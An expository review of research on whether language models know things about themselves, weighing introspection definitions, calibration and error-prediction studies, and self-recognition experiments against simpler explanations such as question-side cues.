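# Simpler explanations for evidence that AI systems know things about themselves

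## What a claim of self-knowledge requires and what counts as a simpler explanation

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make statements about themselves, which researchers call self-reports. A model may give a number for its confidence, say whether it wrote a piece of text, predict how it would behave, or describe what is happening inside it. Some self-reports are accurate, and several experimenters have concluded that models have a form of introspection, the capacity people use to learn about their own minds. Others think the same results have a simpler explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that models have special access to their own states as mixed. Part of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about what such access would be.

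Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra" and adds, "I am about 80% sure." What would make the second sentence count as self-knowledge?

If a model says it is 80% sure that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that figure should be accurate, meaning that about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence should be right. But a model can be accurate without knowing anything about itself. Models learn from text full of people hedging, and *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a phrase like "I am uncertain about this answer" may simply reproduce the places where people tend to write it. The figure may also reflect how hard the question is. Anyone who knew that capital cities are easy but that people often get Australia's wrong could have written 80% without knowing anything about this particular model. The figure tells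 us about the model itself only if it depends on the model's own state, for instance on how narrowly the model favored "Canberra" over "Sydney" internally.

### What a language model does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) writes the probability that the model π produces the token a after the text s as π(a|s). A setting called temperature controls how the model picks. At a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often.

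The model produces "80%" by the same procedure that produced "Canberra". Nobody built in a mechanism to measure the model's confidence and report it as a percentage. If some internal quantity does influence that number, it is because training happened to produce the connection.

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine its computations, so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. Developers then use post-training to turn this base model into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and has a settled way of talking about itself. Post-training therefore affects self-reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, while variants with the same base model but post-training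 that discouraged refusals did better. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples, often done by experimenters to study a particular question. For example, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned models on questions such as whether their own answer to a given prompt would be an even or odd number.

As a model processes a text, each layer computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. Any passing state that a self-report might describe has to be somewhere in these activations. Finding it is hard because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns and not what it learns. One tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the length of a sentence, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information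 is present, and Barez and colleagues urge care about concluding more than that. Such care is important for self-reports because a probe might read the model's chance of being right from its activations even if the model's stated confidence of 80% doesn't depend on that information at all.

### Published standards for introspection

The most permissive recent definition comes from *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025), and one of the stricter definitions is a reply to it. Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. This excludes an account that Google's model Gemini gave of how it wrote a short poem about elephants. The account included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing, and it most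 likely imitates what human writers say about their work. The definition does include a case where Gemini judged its own temperature to be low because its recent responses had been consistent and unadventurous. That report qualifies because it was correct and the temperature had shaped the responses on which it was based.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think a causal link between a state and a correct report of it is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, and a causal chain connects the fever to their statement, but we wouldn't call this introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues define introspection as a process that yields information about a system's internal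 states more reliably than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. The process can still make mistakes. They are also open to excluding processes that yield very low-level facts, such as the value of a single artificial neuron. They require an advantage over third parties for a practical reason. A self-report doesn't remove the need for an outside evaluator if it contains only what the evaluator would have found by the same method.

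Lindsey's four criteria concern how the report comes about and do not mention cost. One is accuracy, which models often fail by claiming knowledge they lack or denying knowledge they have. Another is grounding, which requires the description to depend causally on what it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate but not grounded, because it learned the phrase in training and did not inspect its architecture. Grounding also fails in causal bypassing, where one cause produces both a state and a true report of it, but the state does not affect the report. Internality requires the influence to run inside the model. A model fails this criterion if it notices that it keeps bringing up the same subject and concludes that something is pushing it that way, because any reader of the conversation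 could conclude the same.

Lindsey's fourth criterion, metacognitive representation, requires a model to register internally that it is in a state before it reports that state. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the push toward "love" completes the sentence. The statement is true, it depends on the state, and the influence was internal, but nothing in the model registered that it was thinking about love until the word came out. Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the earlier registration. The indirect evidence comes from asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. The pushed word cannot be the answer to that question, so when the model answers "yes", there must be a further step between the state and the report.

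Other papers have adopted these criteria in full or in part. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as introspective only if it meets all four. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) keep two of them, accuracy and grounding, and stress that a match between what a model says and what it does cannot establish grounding. Establishing grounding requires an experimenter to intervene on the model's internals.

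Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. Privileged access requires a model's report to depend on its internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply. Second-order computation requires the report to come from a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than a first-order one, such as "Canberra is the capital". They include the second condition because ordinary processing can meet the first. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its hidden states to do so, but no one considers this introspection.

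They draw a comparison with computer programs. Every program uses values in memory, but some can also obtain a description of those values and act on it. Behaviour may not reveal which kind of program is running. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an activation vector passes some threshold. This rule would reliably detect tampering and correctly answer Lindsey's yes-or-no question, with an extra step between the state and the word "yes", but it would represent nothing about itself. So the indirect evidence is weaker than it looks, because it rules out the "love" mechanism but not the threshold rule.

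Singh and colleagues say they have no direct test of whether one state represents another, in part because philosophers disagree about what that requires. They suggest some signs that would be stronger evidence. An internal feature that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality, and other parts of the model should use it as information, for example to hedge an answer. It should also not depend only on its usual cue, the size of the activation vector. It should stay inactive when the vector is large for an ordinary reason and respond to tampering that leaves the size unchanged.

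### Where the standards disagree

One hard case meets some of these standards but not others. Binder and colleagues describe how a model could predict its own behaviour through what they call self-simulation. If asked whether its answer to some prompt would be even or odd, the model could internally compute the answer it would give, say 7, and then compute that 7 is odd, without ever writing the 7 down.

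Self-simulation meets Singh and colleagues' privileged-access condition but does not establish their second-order one. The 7 is not in the prompt, so an observer with only the prompt cannot recover it. But getting from 7 to "odd" takes the same kind of step whether the 7 is the model's own forthcoming answer or a number in the user's question, so no part of the process has to represent the answer as the model's own. Lindsey's criteria give a similar result. The report is accurate, it would change if the answer changed, and the answer influences it without passing through written output, but it is unclear whether the process involves metacognitive representation. Naphade and colleagues would count self-simulation as introspection. Their definition requires only that a model can directly and accurately compute f(π(a|s), s), a function of its own next-word probabilities, to be introspective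 with respect to a property f. It does not specify how the model does so.

The definition by Song and colleagues is harder to apply. They say that a model which prompts itself and then reads the result is not introspecting, because a third party can also prompt it, with no more computation. Self-simulation looks like the same process moved inside the model. An outsider can run the model once, see a 7 and know that 7 is odd, so the model seems to have no advantage. Yet they also cite the finding of Binder and colleagues, that a model can predict itself better than a second model can, as evidence of privileged self-access. If self-simulation explains that finding, the two statements are compatible only when the third party is not allowed to run the model. Singh and colleagues observe in a different experiment that access can be privileged relative to an observer who sees a single conversation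 but not relative to one who may sample the model's choices freely. A claim of privileged access is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the outsider may observe or run.

### Self-knowledge in people and animals

Some accounts of human self-knowledge require much less than any of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) describes views on which people learn about their own minds much as they learn about other people's, by observing behaviour and applying a theory of how minds work. Someone may conclude that they like Thai food because they keep driving across town to get it. On such a view, a model that inferred its confidence from its own hesitant wording would know itself in an ordinary human way. Comșa and Shanahan say that their definition matches these views. Singh and colleagues do not dispute this, but reply that such inference is easier to achieve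 and is not what makes claims about introspective models interesting.

Transparency accounts are permissive in another way. Gareth Evans observed that people who want to know whether they believe a third world war is coming think about the world, and hardly at all about themselves. Alex Byrne has turned this into a rule: if P, believe that you believe that P. A model that reached "80%" by weighing the case for Canberra against the case for Sydney would be doing something close to what Evans described. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, objects that asking oneself whether P may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. The objection applies fairly well to models, because a request for confidence may prompt a new assessment of the question that has little to do with the state that produced "Canberra".

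Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In the best-known study, shoppers chose among pairs of stockings, and the position of a pair influenced their choice. The shoppers appeared to be unaware of this, and some denied it when the experimenters suggested it. In a related experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, participants judged a supposed job applicant. Being told that they would later meet the applicant strongly affected how flexible they thought the person was, but they denied that it had any effect. They also said that a spilled cup of coffee had affected how sympathetic the applicant seemed, when it had not.

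According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nisbett and Bellows also asked outside observers to guess how much each factor would matter, and the guesses closely resembled the participants' reports about themselves. If observers with no access to a person's mind explain that person's judgments the same way the person does, the person is probably relying on the same common theories as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson allow that self-reports are sometimes right, when the real cause is also noticeable and plausible. In their view, even these correct reports come from the theories and are correct by luck.

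Their conclusion has since been narrowed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study tests whether people know what caused a decision, not whether they can introspect on the process of deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists and philosophers now tend to accept a moderate version, in which people have some advantage in explaining their own behavior, but a smaller one than most people think.

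Researchers studying animals faced the second-order problem well before researchers studying language models did. Singh and colleagues recall that J. David Smith and co-workers, and Robert Hampton in a 2001 paper called *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember*, offered behavioural evidence that animals monitor their own uncertainty. Peter Carruthers reinterpreted this evidence in first-order terms in 2008. Suppose an animal can attempt a difficult discrimination for a large reward or skip it for a small one, and it skips the hardest ones. It may register that it is unsure, or it may have learned to avoid stimuli in that range because they rarely led to a reward, which requires no representation of its own state. Singh and colleagues argue that progress eventually required neural evidence alongside the behaviour, and that researchers on language models are better placed in this respect because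 a model's internal computations are fully observable.

### Building a rival explanation

Here, a simpler explanation is one that accounts for a result without using information a model has only about itself, and that is precise enough to predict a score. "The model is just imitating its training data" does not qualify, because it fits every possible result. Making such a suspicion testable takes four steps, which the Canberra exchange can illustrate.

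1. State the claim as a prediction. "The model knows how reliable it is" excludes very little. "Across a thousand trivia questions, the model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, by at least this margin" excludes a lot.
2. List the information that a rival would need in order to do as well. For trivia this might be the subject and wording of each question, together with how often models in general get such questions right.
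3. Build the rival and give it the same test. A classifier that sees only the questions, and never the model that will answer them, could produce confidence figures of its own.
4. Find a condition in which the claim and the rival predict different results. Such a condition is a control. An experimenter might fine-tune the model on a few hundred obscure facts and then ask about them. If the model's confidence draws on its own state it should rise on those questions, whereas the classifier sees only obscure questions and should stay low.

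Critics of a result skip the third step more often than any other, but it can be decisive without the fourth. Singh and colleagues trained probes on the encoded input alone and matched the scores that other researchers had offered as evidence of introspection. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the task does not require privileged access. It does not show whether the model does the task without such access, or whether a better version of the task would require it.

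Some invented probabilities show why the fourth step matters most. Suppose that self-knowledge gives a 0.9 chance of well-matched confidence on ordinary trivia, and that the question-only rival gives the same chance. Observing well-matched confidence then doesn't favour either explanation, so a reader who began at even odds should stay there. Now suppose that on the obscure facts self-knowledge gives a 0.9 chance of raised confidence and the rival gives 0.2. If confidence rises, the result favours self-knowledge by 4.5 to 1. A reader who began at even odds should move to about 82%, and a sceptic who began at 20% should move to about 53%.

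If the control fails, the same numbers favour the rival by 8 to 1, because the probability of no rise was 0.1 under self-knowledge and 0.8 under the rival. When the rival is vague and no one has built the classifier, no one can say whether the probability of a rise under the rival should be 0.2 or 0.7. At 0.7, a successful control would favour self-knowledge by less than 1.3 to 1.

Ruling out one simpler explanation does not rule out the others, and there are several kinds. When a model predicts whether it can answer a question, it may be judging how hard the question would be for anyone. When it has to pick out its own writing, it may be choosing the better text. It may describe itself using a training-data prior, an expectation learned from text about how AI assistants usually behave. It may be repeating its most common answer. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model whose number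 completions are even 80% of the time can predict their parity with 80% accuracy by always saying "even". It may infer its state from output that anyone can read. It may have a response bias, a general lean toward "yes" that an experimental manipulation happens to strengthen. It may be reacting to anything unusual in the text or in its activations, without distinguishing between the two. Finally, a report may be accurate through causal bypassing, in which training instills both a disposition and a true description of it, without the disposition causing the description. Causal bypassing is the hardest to detect from outside, because the report stays accurate unless someone changes the disposition alone.

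## Confidence that matches accuracy

When a model answers "Canberra" with 80% confidence, anyone can check whether about 80% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Large models often do well on this test, and several researchers have taken this as a sign that the models know what they know. The strength of that evidence depends on how the confidence is scored and how well someone with no access to the model could do on the same test.

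### Two ways to score confidence

A model is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. To measure this, researchers usually divide a model's answers into ten groups by confidence and compare the average confidence in each group with the share of right answers. The average gap is called the expected calibration error, and it is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence figures give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but an AUROC of 0.5. Halving all of another model's confidence figures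 would change its calibration but not its AUROC, because the answers would stay in the same order.

A good result on both scores still doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 geography questions right and 50 of 100 chess questions. An outsider who has seen only these totals says "90%" for every geography question and "50%" for every chess question, which is perfectly calibrated. Pairing each of the 140 right answers with each of the 60 wrong ones makes 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of them, the right answer is from geography and the wrong one from chess, so the outsider ranks them correctly. In 500, the subjects are reversed and the outsider ranks them incorrectly. In the other 3,400, both answers are from the same subject, so they tie, and each tie counts as half. The AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or about 0.74.

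Within each subject, the outsider gives every answer the same figure, so the AUROC is 0.5 for geography alone and for chess alone. The outsider can't tell which geography questions the model will miss. An AUROC of 0.74 on a mixed test could therefore come from knowing only the two subject averages.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 and found that the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated on question answering. By contrast, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights and found that the largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

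Kadavath and colleagues then introduced two measures that many later papers have used. One is P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with the answer it wrote earlier and asked whether that answer is true or false. Calibration was poor unless the prompt included worked examples. On short-answer tasks, models also judged an answer more accurately after seeing several other answers they had given to the same question.

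P(True) is largely a judgment about the world. Whether George Washington was the first US president does not depend on who gave that answer, and an outsider who knows more than the model should be able to judge the model's answer better than the model can.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is closer to a judgment about the model, because the model produces it before giving any answer. For each trivia question, the experimenters sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict that share from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.86. The same trivia-trained model scored 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.69 on writing Python functions, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on a passage-completion task. Its calibration on these unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

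P(IK) also responded to changes in what the model could answer. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" it was 18%. It rose to 78% when the experimenters put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the model had never been trained on questions with articles attached. This generalization is impressive, but it does not distinguish self-knowledge from a simpler explanation, because anyone who saw the article above the question would have expected the model to do better.

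### Subtracting what the question gives away

Kadavath and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that P(IK) reflects how hard a question is in general. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to measure how much of such a score the question alone could explain. They distinguish model-side information, such as whether the model has learned a particular fact, from question-side information, which anyone can get from the question without knowing which model will answer it.

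The subject of a question can help predict whether a model's answer will be marked right, as with geography and chess. So can its format, since a guess on a yes-or-no question is right about half the time. Even mistakes in the answer key can help. ParaRel, a collection of factual questions, includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the key accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A predictor can improve its score by learning that answers to questions about people's fields tend to be marked wrong, which has nothing to do with what the model knows.

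Seo and colleagues estimate the combined contribution of all such cues without having to list them. They call this estimate the Approximate Question-side Effect and calculate it for ParaRel as follows.

1. Ask the model, here Llama-3-8B, every question, and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the model's activations just before it begins each answer, and train a probe to predict from them whether the answer will be right. The AUROC of this probe is the score that earlier work treated as self-awareness.
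3. Run the same questions through sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million weights, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers that capture its general meaning. Train a second classifier to predict Llama's errors from those numbers. Its AUROC is the Approximate Question-side Effect.
4. Subtract the encoder's score from the probe's. The remainder is the estimate of what the model-side information contributes.

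The encoder's only information about Llama is the marks in its training examples, and it is too small to have learned many facts. Seo and colleagues ran the comparison on ordinary test questions, then again with the questions divided so that no subject appeared in both training and test. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100, so chance is 50. Explain is a set of requests for longer descriptions of people and things.

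| Model and questions | Encoder | Probe of the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ParaRel | 82.6 | 88.8 | 6.2 |
| Llama 8B, ParaRel, new subjects | 57.6 | 70.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 70B, ParaRel | 87.0 | 89.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama 70B, ParaRel, new subjects | 53.3 | 68.7 | 15.4 |
| Llama 8B, Explain | 69.4 | 84.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 8B, Explain, new subjects | 61.9 | 68.6 | 6.7 |

On ordinary ParaRel questions, an encoder with no access to Llama could reproduce most of what looked like self-awareness. On questions about new subjects, the encoder's score fell nearly to chance, which suggests that it had mostly learned which subjects Llama was bad at. The probe's score also fell, from 88.8 to 70.3, so the probe had probably relied on the same shortcut. But it still scored well above the encoder, which is the best evidence in the experiment that Llama's activations contain more than the subject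 of the question.

### Whether the scores can be subtracted

Seo and colleagues notice that the difference on ParaRel grows when the subjects are new, and they conclude that the probe makes more use of model-side information once the question-side shortcuts are gone. This conclusion holds only if AUROC scores are additive, meaning that the score from both kinds of information is the sum of the scores from each. Raw AUROC scores can't be additive, because two useless sources would each score 50 and add up to 100, a perfect score.

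Measuring each score from 50 removes that absurdity but leaves a deeper problem, which is that improvement gets harder near the top of the scale. Suppose the question and the model's own state give two independent signals, each following a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that a probe combines them as well as possible. Each AUROC then corresponds to a number z, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area below it, and it is the squares of these numbers that add up:

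z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

On ordinary ParaRel questions, the encoder's AUROC of 82.6 corresponds to a z of 0.94 and the probe's 88.8 to 1.21. The model-side signal must then have a z of about 0.77, which would give an AUROC of 78 by itself. With new subjects, the same calculation gives a z of 0.50, or an AUROC of 69. Under these assumptions the model-side signal became weaker, although simple subtraction suggests that it doubled. A signal with an AUROC of 69 by itself adds 13 points to an encoder that scores 57.6, but only 3 points to one that scores 82.6.

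The assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly, and the two kinds of information probably overlap. For example, a model that has read little history will have a weak internal signal on most history questions, and the subject of the question already predicts that weakness. Subtracting attributes all of this overlap to the question. A small remainder therefore shows that information from the question would have been enough for most of the score, but it doesn't show which information the probe used. The results on Explain are another reason for caution, because the difference there fell from 15.3 to 6.7 with new subjects, and it also fell for the 70B model.

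### A better-informed outsider

The small encoder may also miss some information available from the question. It can detect that a question is about film, but it may not detect that the film is obscure. If so, some information from the question remains after the subtraction and is counted as self-knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used much stronger outside models for comparison. They trained probes to predict the errors of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Some probes read the activations of the model whose errors they predicted. Others read those of a different language model or of an encoder with 8 billion weights, several hundred times the size of sBERT. On full test sets, using the model's own activations gave almost no consistent advantage.

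Both papers use two sets of factual questions, Mintaka and HotpotQA. On both sets, Seo and colleagues found that a probe of Llama-3-8B scored at least 10 points above the small encoder in a direct comparison of AUROCs. Ashuach and colleagues found that a probe of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.2 points above the best outsider on Mintaka and 1.2 points below it on HotpotQA. The papers used different probes and averaged their results differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the small encoder was too weak to show how much an outsider can predict.

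The small encoder probably underestimates how well the question alone predicts whether a model will answer correctly, while another language model may overestimate it. The other model has learned facts of its own, and its activations may indicate whether it can answer the question itself. Pairs of models in this study were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a signal about one model's success is a good predictor of another's. Ashuach and colleagues argue that this can hide real self-knowledge.

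Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, were correct. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Llama's errors. Qwen is the more accurate of the two on MMLU, so it was better able to notice when an answer was wrong. This is what one would expect if P(True) is a judgment about the world.

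When the predictor saw only the question, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues take the near-tie as evidence that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting that Llama would be right would have scored about the same. Neither model seems to have done better than that, so comparing them can't show much about which has better information.

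Their other results are more informative. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models, and it predicted the errors of Llama3-70B with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). The comparison was uneven because the small model had been trained for the task and Llama had not. A fairer test used Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in the training data. The small model still reached 0.876, slightly better than a version trained on Phi's record alone. Its input included Phi's answers, so it may have been checking them against its own knowledge, but it cannot have been using anything particular to Phi.

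### Keeping the question fixed

A cleaner way to separate the two kinds of information is to ask different models the same question. A predictor that uses only the question must give the same estimate for every model.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of 12 billion weights, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two got right. On the 650 that only A got right, A's average P(IK), its estimated probability of knowing the answer, was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. The differences are in the direction you would expect from self-knowledge, but they are small. They also have a simpler explanation, because each model had learned P(IK) from its own record. A could have learned that it tends to get sports questions right, for instance, without having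 any signal about a particular question.

Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model on the other's successes and failures as well as its own. Both models predicted A's results with an AUROC of 0.863. For B's results, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. They call these findings mixed but encouraging. B may have been the better predictor in general by about 0.013, and each model may also have had an advantage of about 0.013 when predicting itself. The two effects would cancel out for A's results and add up for B's. This explanation fits the scores well, but four scores from a single pair of models are weak evidence.

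Ashuach and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale. They trained their probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the model and the outsider had different results. On factual questions, the model's own activations now did better in all nine combinations of model and question set. After they added a 32-billion-weight model to the outsiders, the nine leads ranged from 1.5 to 3.4 points, and seven were statistically significant. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one might expect if it depends on whether the model retrieves the fact. There was no advantage in mathematics, seemingly because whether a model can solve a problem depends mainly on the problem, which the outsider is also given.

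This is the best evidence of model-specific information among these studies, but the signal is weak. The reported percentages imply that the models' own activations reached an AUROC of only about 50 to 57 on these questions, where 50 is chance. The choice of questions also puts the outsider at a disadvantage. If its activations indicate that it can answer a question, a probe will usually rate the other model as more likely to answer it too, but on these questions the other model is always wrong when the outsider is right. This probably exaggerates the lead. It can't easily explain why there is one at all, because the outsider is at this disadvantage only if its activations contain information about its own success in particular.

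None of these experiments changes what a single model knows, which researchers could do by fine-tuning it on obscure facts. In a stricter version, they would split the facts at random and fine-tune one copy of the model on each half. The halves would not differ systematically in subject or format, so if each copy were more confident about the facts it had learned than about the others, features of the questions could not explain the result.

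### Familiar names and the feeling of knowing

Ashuach and colleagues also tested which parts of a question the probes relied on. They reduced each question to its names and nouns, put these into a sentence beginning "This text discusses", and ran the sentence through the model. Probes trained on the resulting activations kept about three-quarters of their above-chance score on two of the factual sets and about half on Mintaka. Much of the signal therefore comes from the people and things a question mentions, regardless of what it asks about them.

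This could still be a kind of self-knowledge. An outsider could guess that most models know a lot about Abraham Lincoln because he is famous, but how much a particular model has learned about him is a fact about that model. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that is weak on history but happens to know about Lincoln. A predictor that relies on a question's subject would predict that the model will fail on a question about him, while one that could detect what the model retrieves would not.

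Psychologists have a similar question about the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer before producing it. In 1993 Asher Koriat proposed, as Seo and colleagues summarize, that people go by what the question brings to mind, including how much comes and how easily. This differs from going by how familiar the question sounds, because what comes to mind depends on the person's own memory. It is still an indirect guide, since a lot of wrong information can come to mind easily. A model whose confidence followed the amount it retrieved would be using model-side information and doing roughly what people do. The experiment with names and nouns can't show whether that is happening, because either general fame or the model's own store of facts would produce the result.

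### Knowledge and willingness to answer

Models can also express confidence by choosing whether to answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates two influences on this choice. Sensitivity is how well the model's internal evidence distinguishes questions it would get right from those it would get wrong. The criterion is how much evidence the model requires before answering. AUROC measures sensitivity because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. The number of questions a model declines depends on both sensitivity and the criterion.

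Post-training can change how confident a model is without much effect on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained as an assistant looked badly calibrated, but a single adjustment to its temperature largely fixed this on several tests. With two options, this adjustment moves every probability toward 50% but keeps their order the same. The assistant had therefore become overconfident without necessarily losing information about which answers were likely to be right.

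The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, in which models can answer or decline factual questions on many subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model guesses instead of declining. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, showed that this rate has little to do with how much a model knows. GPT-5 got 39% of the questions right and guessed on 81% of the rest, while Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% right and guessed on only 26% of the rest.

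The differences were still large in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compared that Google model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon answered 50% of the questions correctly and had a guess rate of 15%, while Astra answered 63% correctly and had a guess rate of 51%. Their overall scores, which account for wrong answers, were nearly equal, at 42 and 43. After an update to the test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guess rates of 4% for Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a guess rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, although only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly.

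A low guess rate doesn't by itself show self-knowledge, because a model could get one by declining questions at random. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, but it declines 90 of them at random. It would give 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones. Its guess rate would be about 4%, because it answered only 4 of the 94 questions it didn't get right. Argon is clearly not doing this. It got 48% of the questions right on the updated test, which means only about 2% were wrong, so about 96% of the answers it gave were correct.

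Carbon got 10 more questions per hundred right than Argon, and about 2 or 3 more wrong. It may know more than Argon, or it may have a lower threshold for answering and so attempt questions that Argon would decline. We can't tell which from the published rates, because we don't know whether the answers Argon withheld would have been right.

A high guess rate is also ambiguous, because GPT-6.2 Astra may lack any signal that an answer is likely to be wrong, or it may have the signal and answer anyway. To find out, a tester would have to make each model answer every question and state its confidence, then compute the AUROC. The tester would also have to give an outsider the same test, because the questions cover many subjects, and a model that is good at some and bad at others can get a respectable AUROC from that difference alone.

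## Picking out its own writing

Asking a model to recognize its own writing looks like a better test of self-knowledge than asking it to judge its own answers, because who wrote a text is a fact about the author. In these experiments, a model sees a text without the conversation it came from and has to decide whether it wrote the text. Several models do better than chance, but researchers still disagree about whether this amounts to recognition (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026).

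### Three experiments that disagree

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize news articles. They showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person, and asked which was its own. All three models scored above 50%, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. When the experimenters showed one summary at a time, only GPT-4 could tell authors apart to any real extent, but it put the probability that it had written any given summary, including its own, below 20%. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 put that probability above 70% whoever the author was. The models also tended to prefer their own summaries, and this preference increased as recognition improved.

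In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) found no consistent self-recognition in ten models. Borrowing the idea of a bank's security question, they had each model write questions whose answers should reveal whether another copy of itself had replied. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and each had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five. The researchers removed answers that named a model or a company. Some models scored above chance and others well below it.

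*Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested ten newer models on 2,000 texts, a tenth of them written by each model. When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When they only had to decide whether they had written a text themselves, always answering "no" would have scored 90%, but they averaged 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500.

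A model can have information about who wrote a text and still score near chance, because accuracy also depends on how readily it claims authorship. GPT-4.1 always named itself, and a model that does this is right about a tenth of the time on a set with equal numbers of texts from each model, even if it can recognize its own writing. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case it reasoned that claiming authorship without certainty wasn't a good idea. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities a model gave to its own texts and to others. By this measure, GPT-4 did better than chance even though it denied writing almost all the texts.

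### Credit for the better text

A model with no idea which answer is its own should score at chance, so one that scores much lower must be choosing other models' answers for some reason. Davidson and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Most models favored answers from the same models, in an order that resembled public rankings of ability, although GPT-4 was a clear exception. The pattern was largely the same when the experimenters asked models which answer they preferred instead of which they had written.

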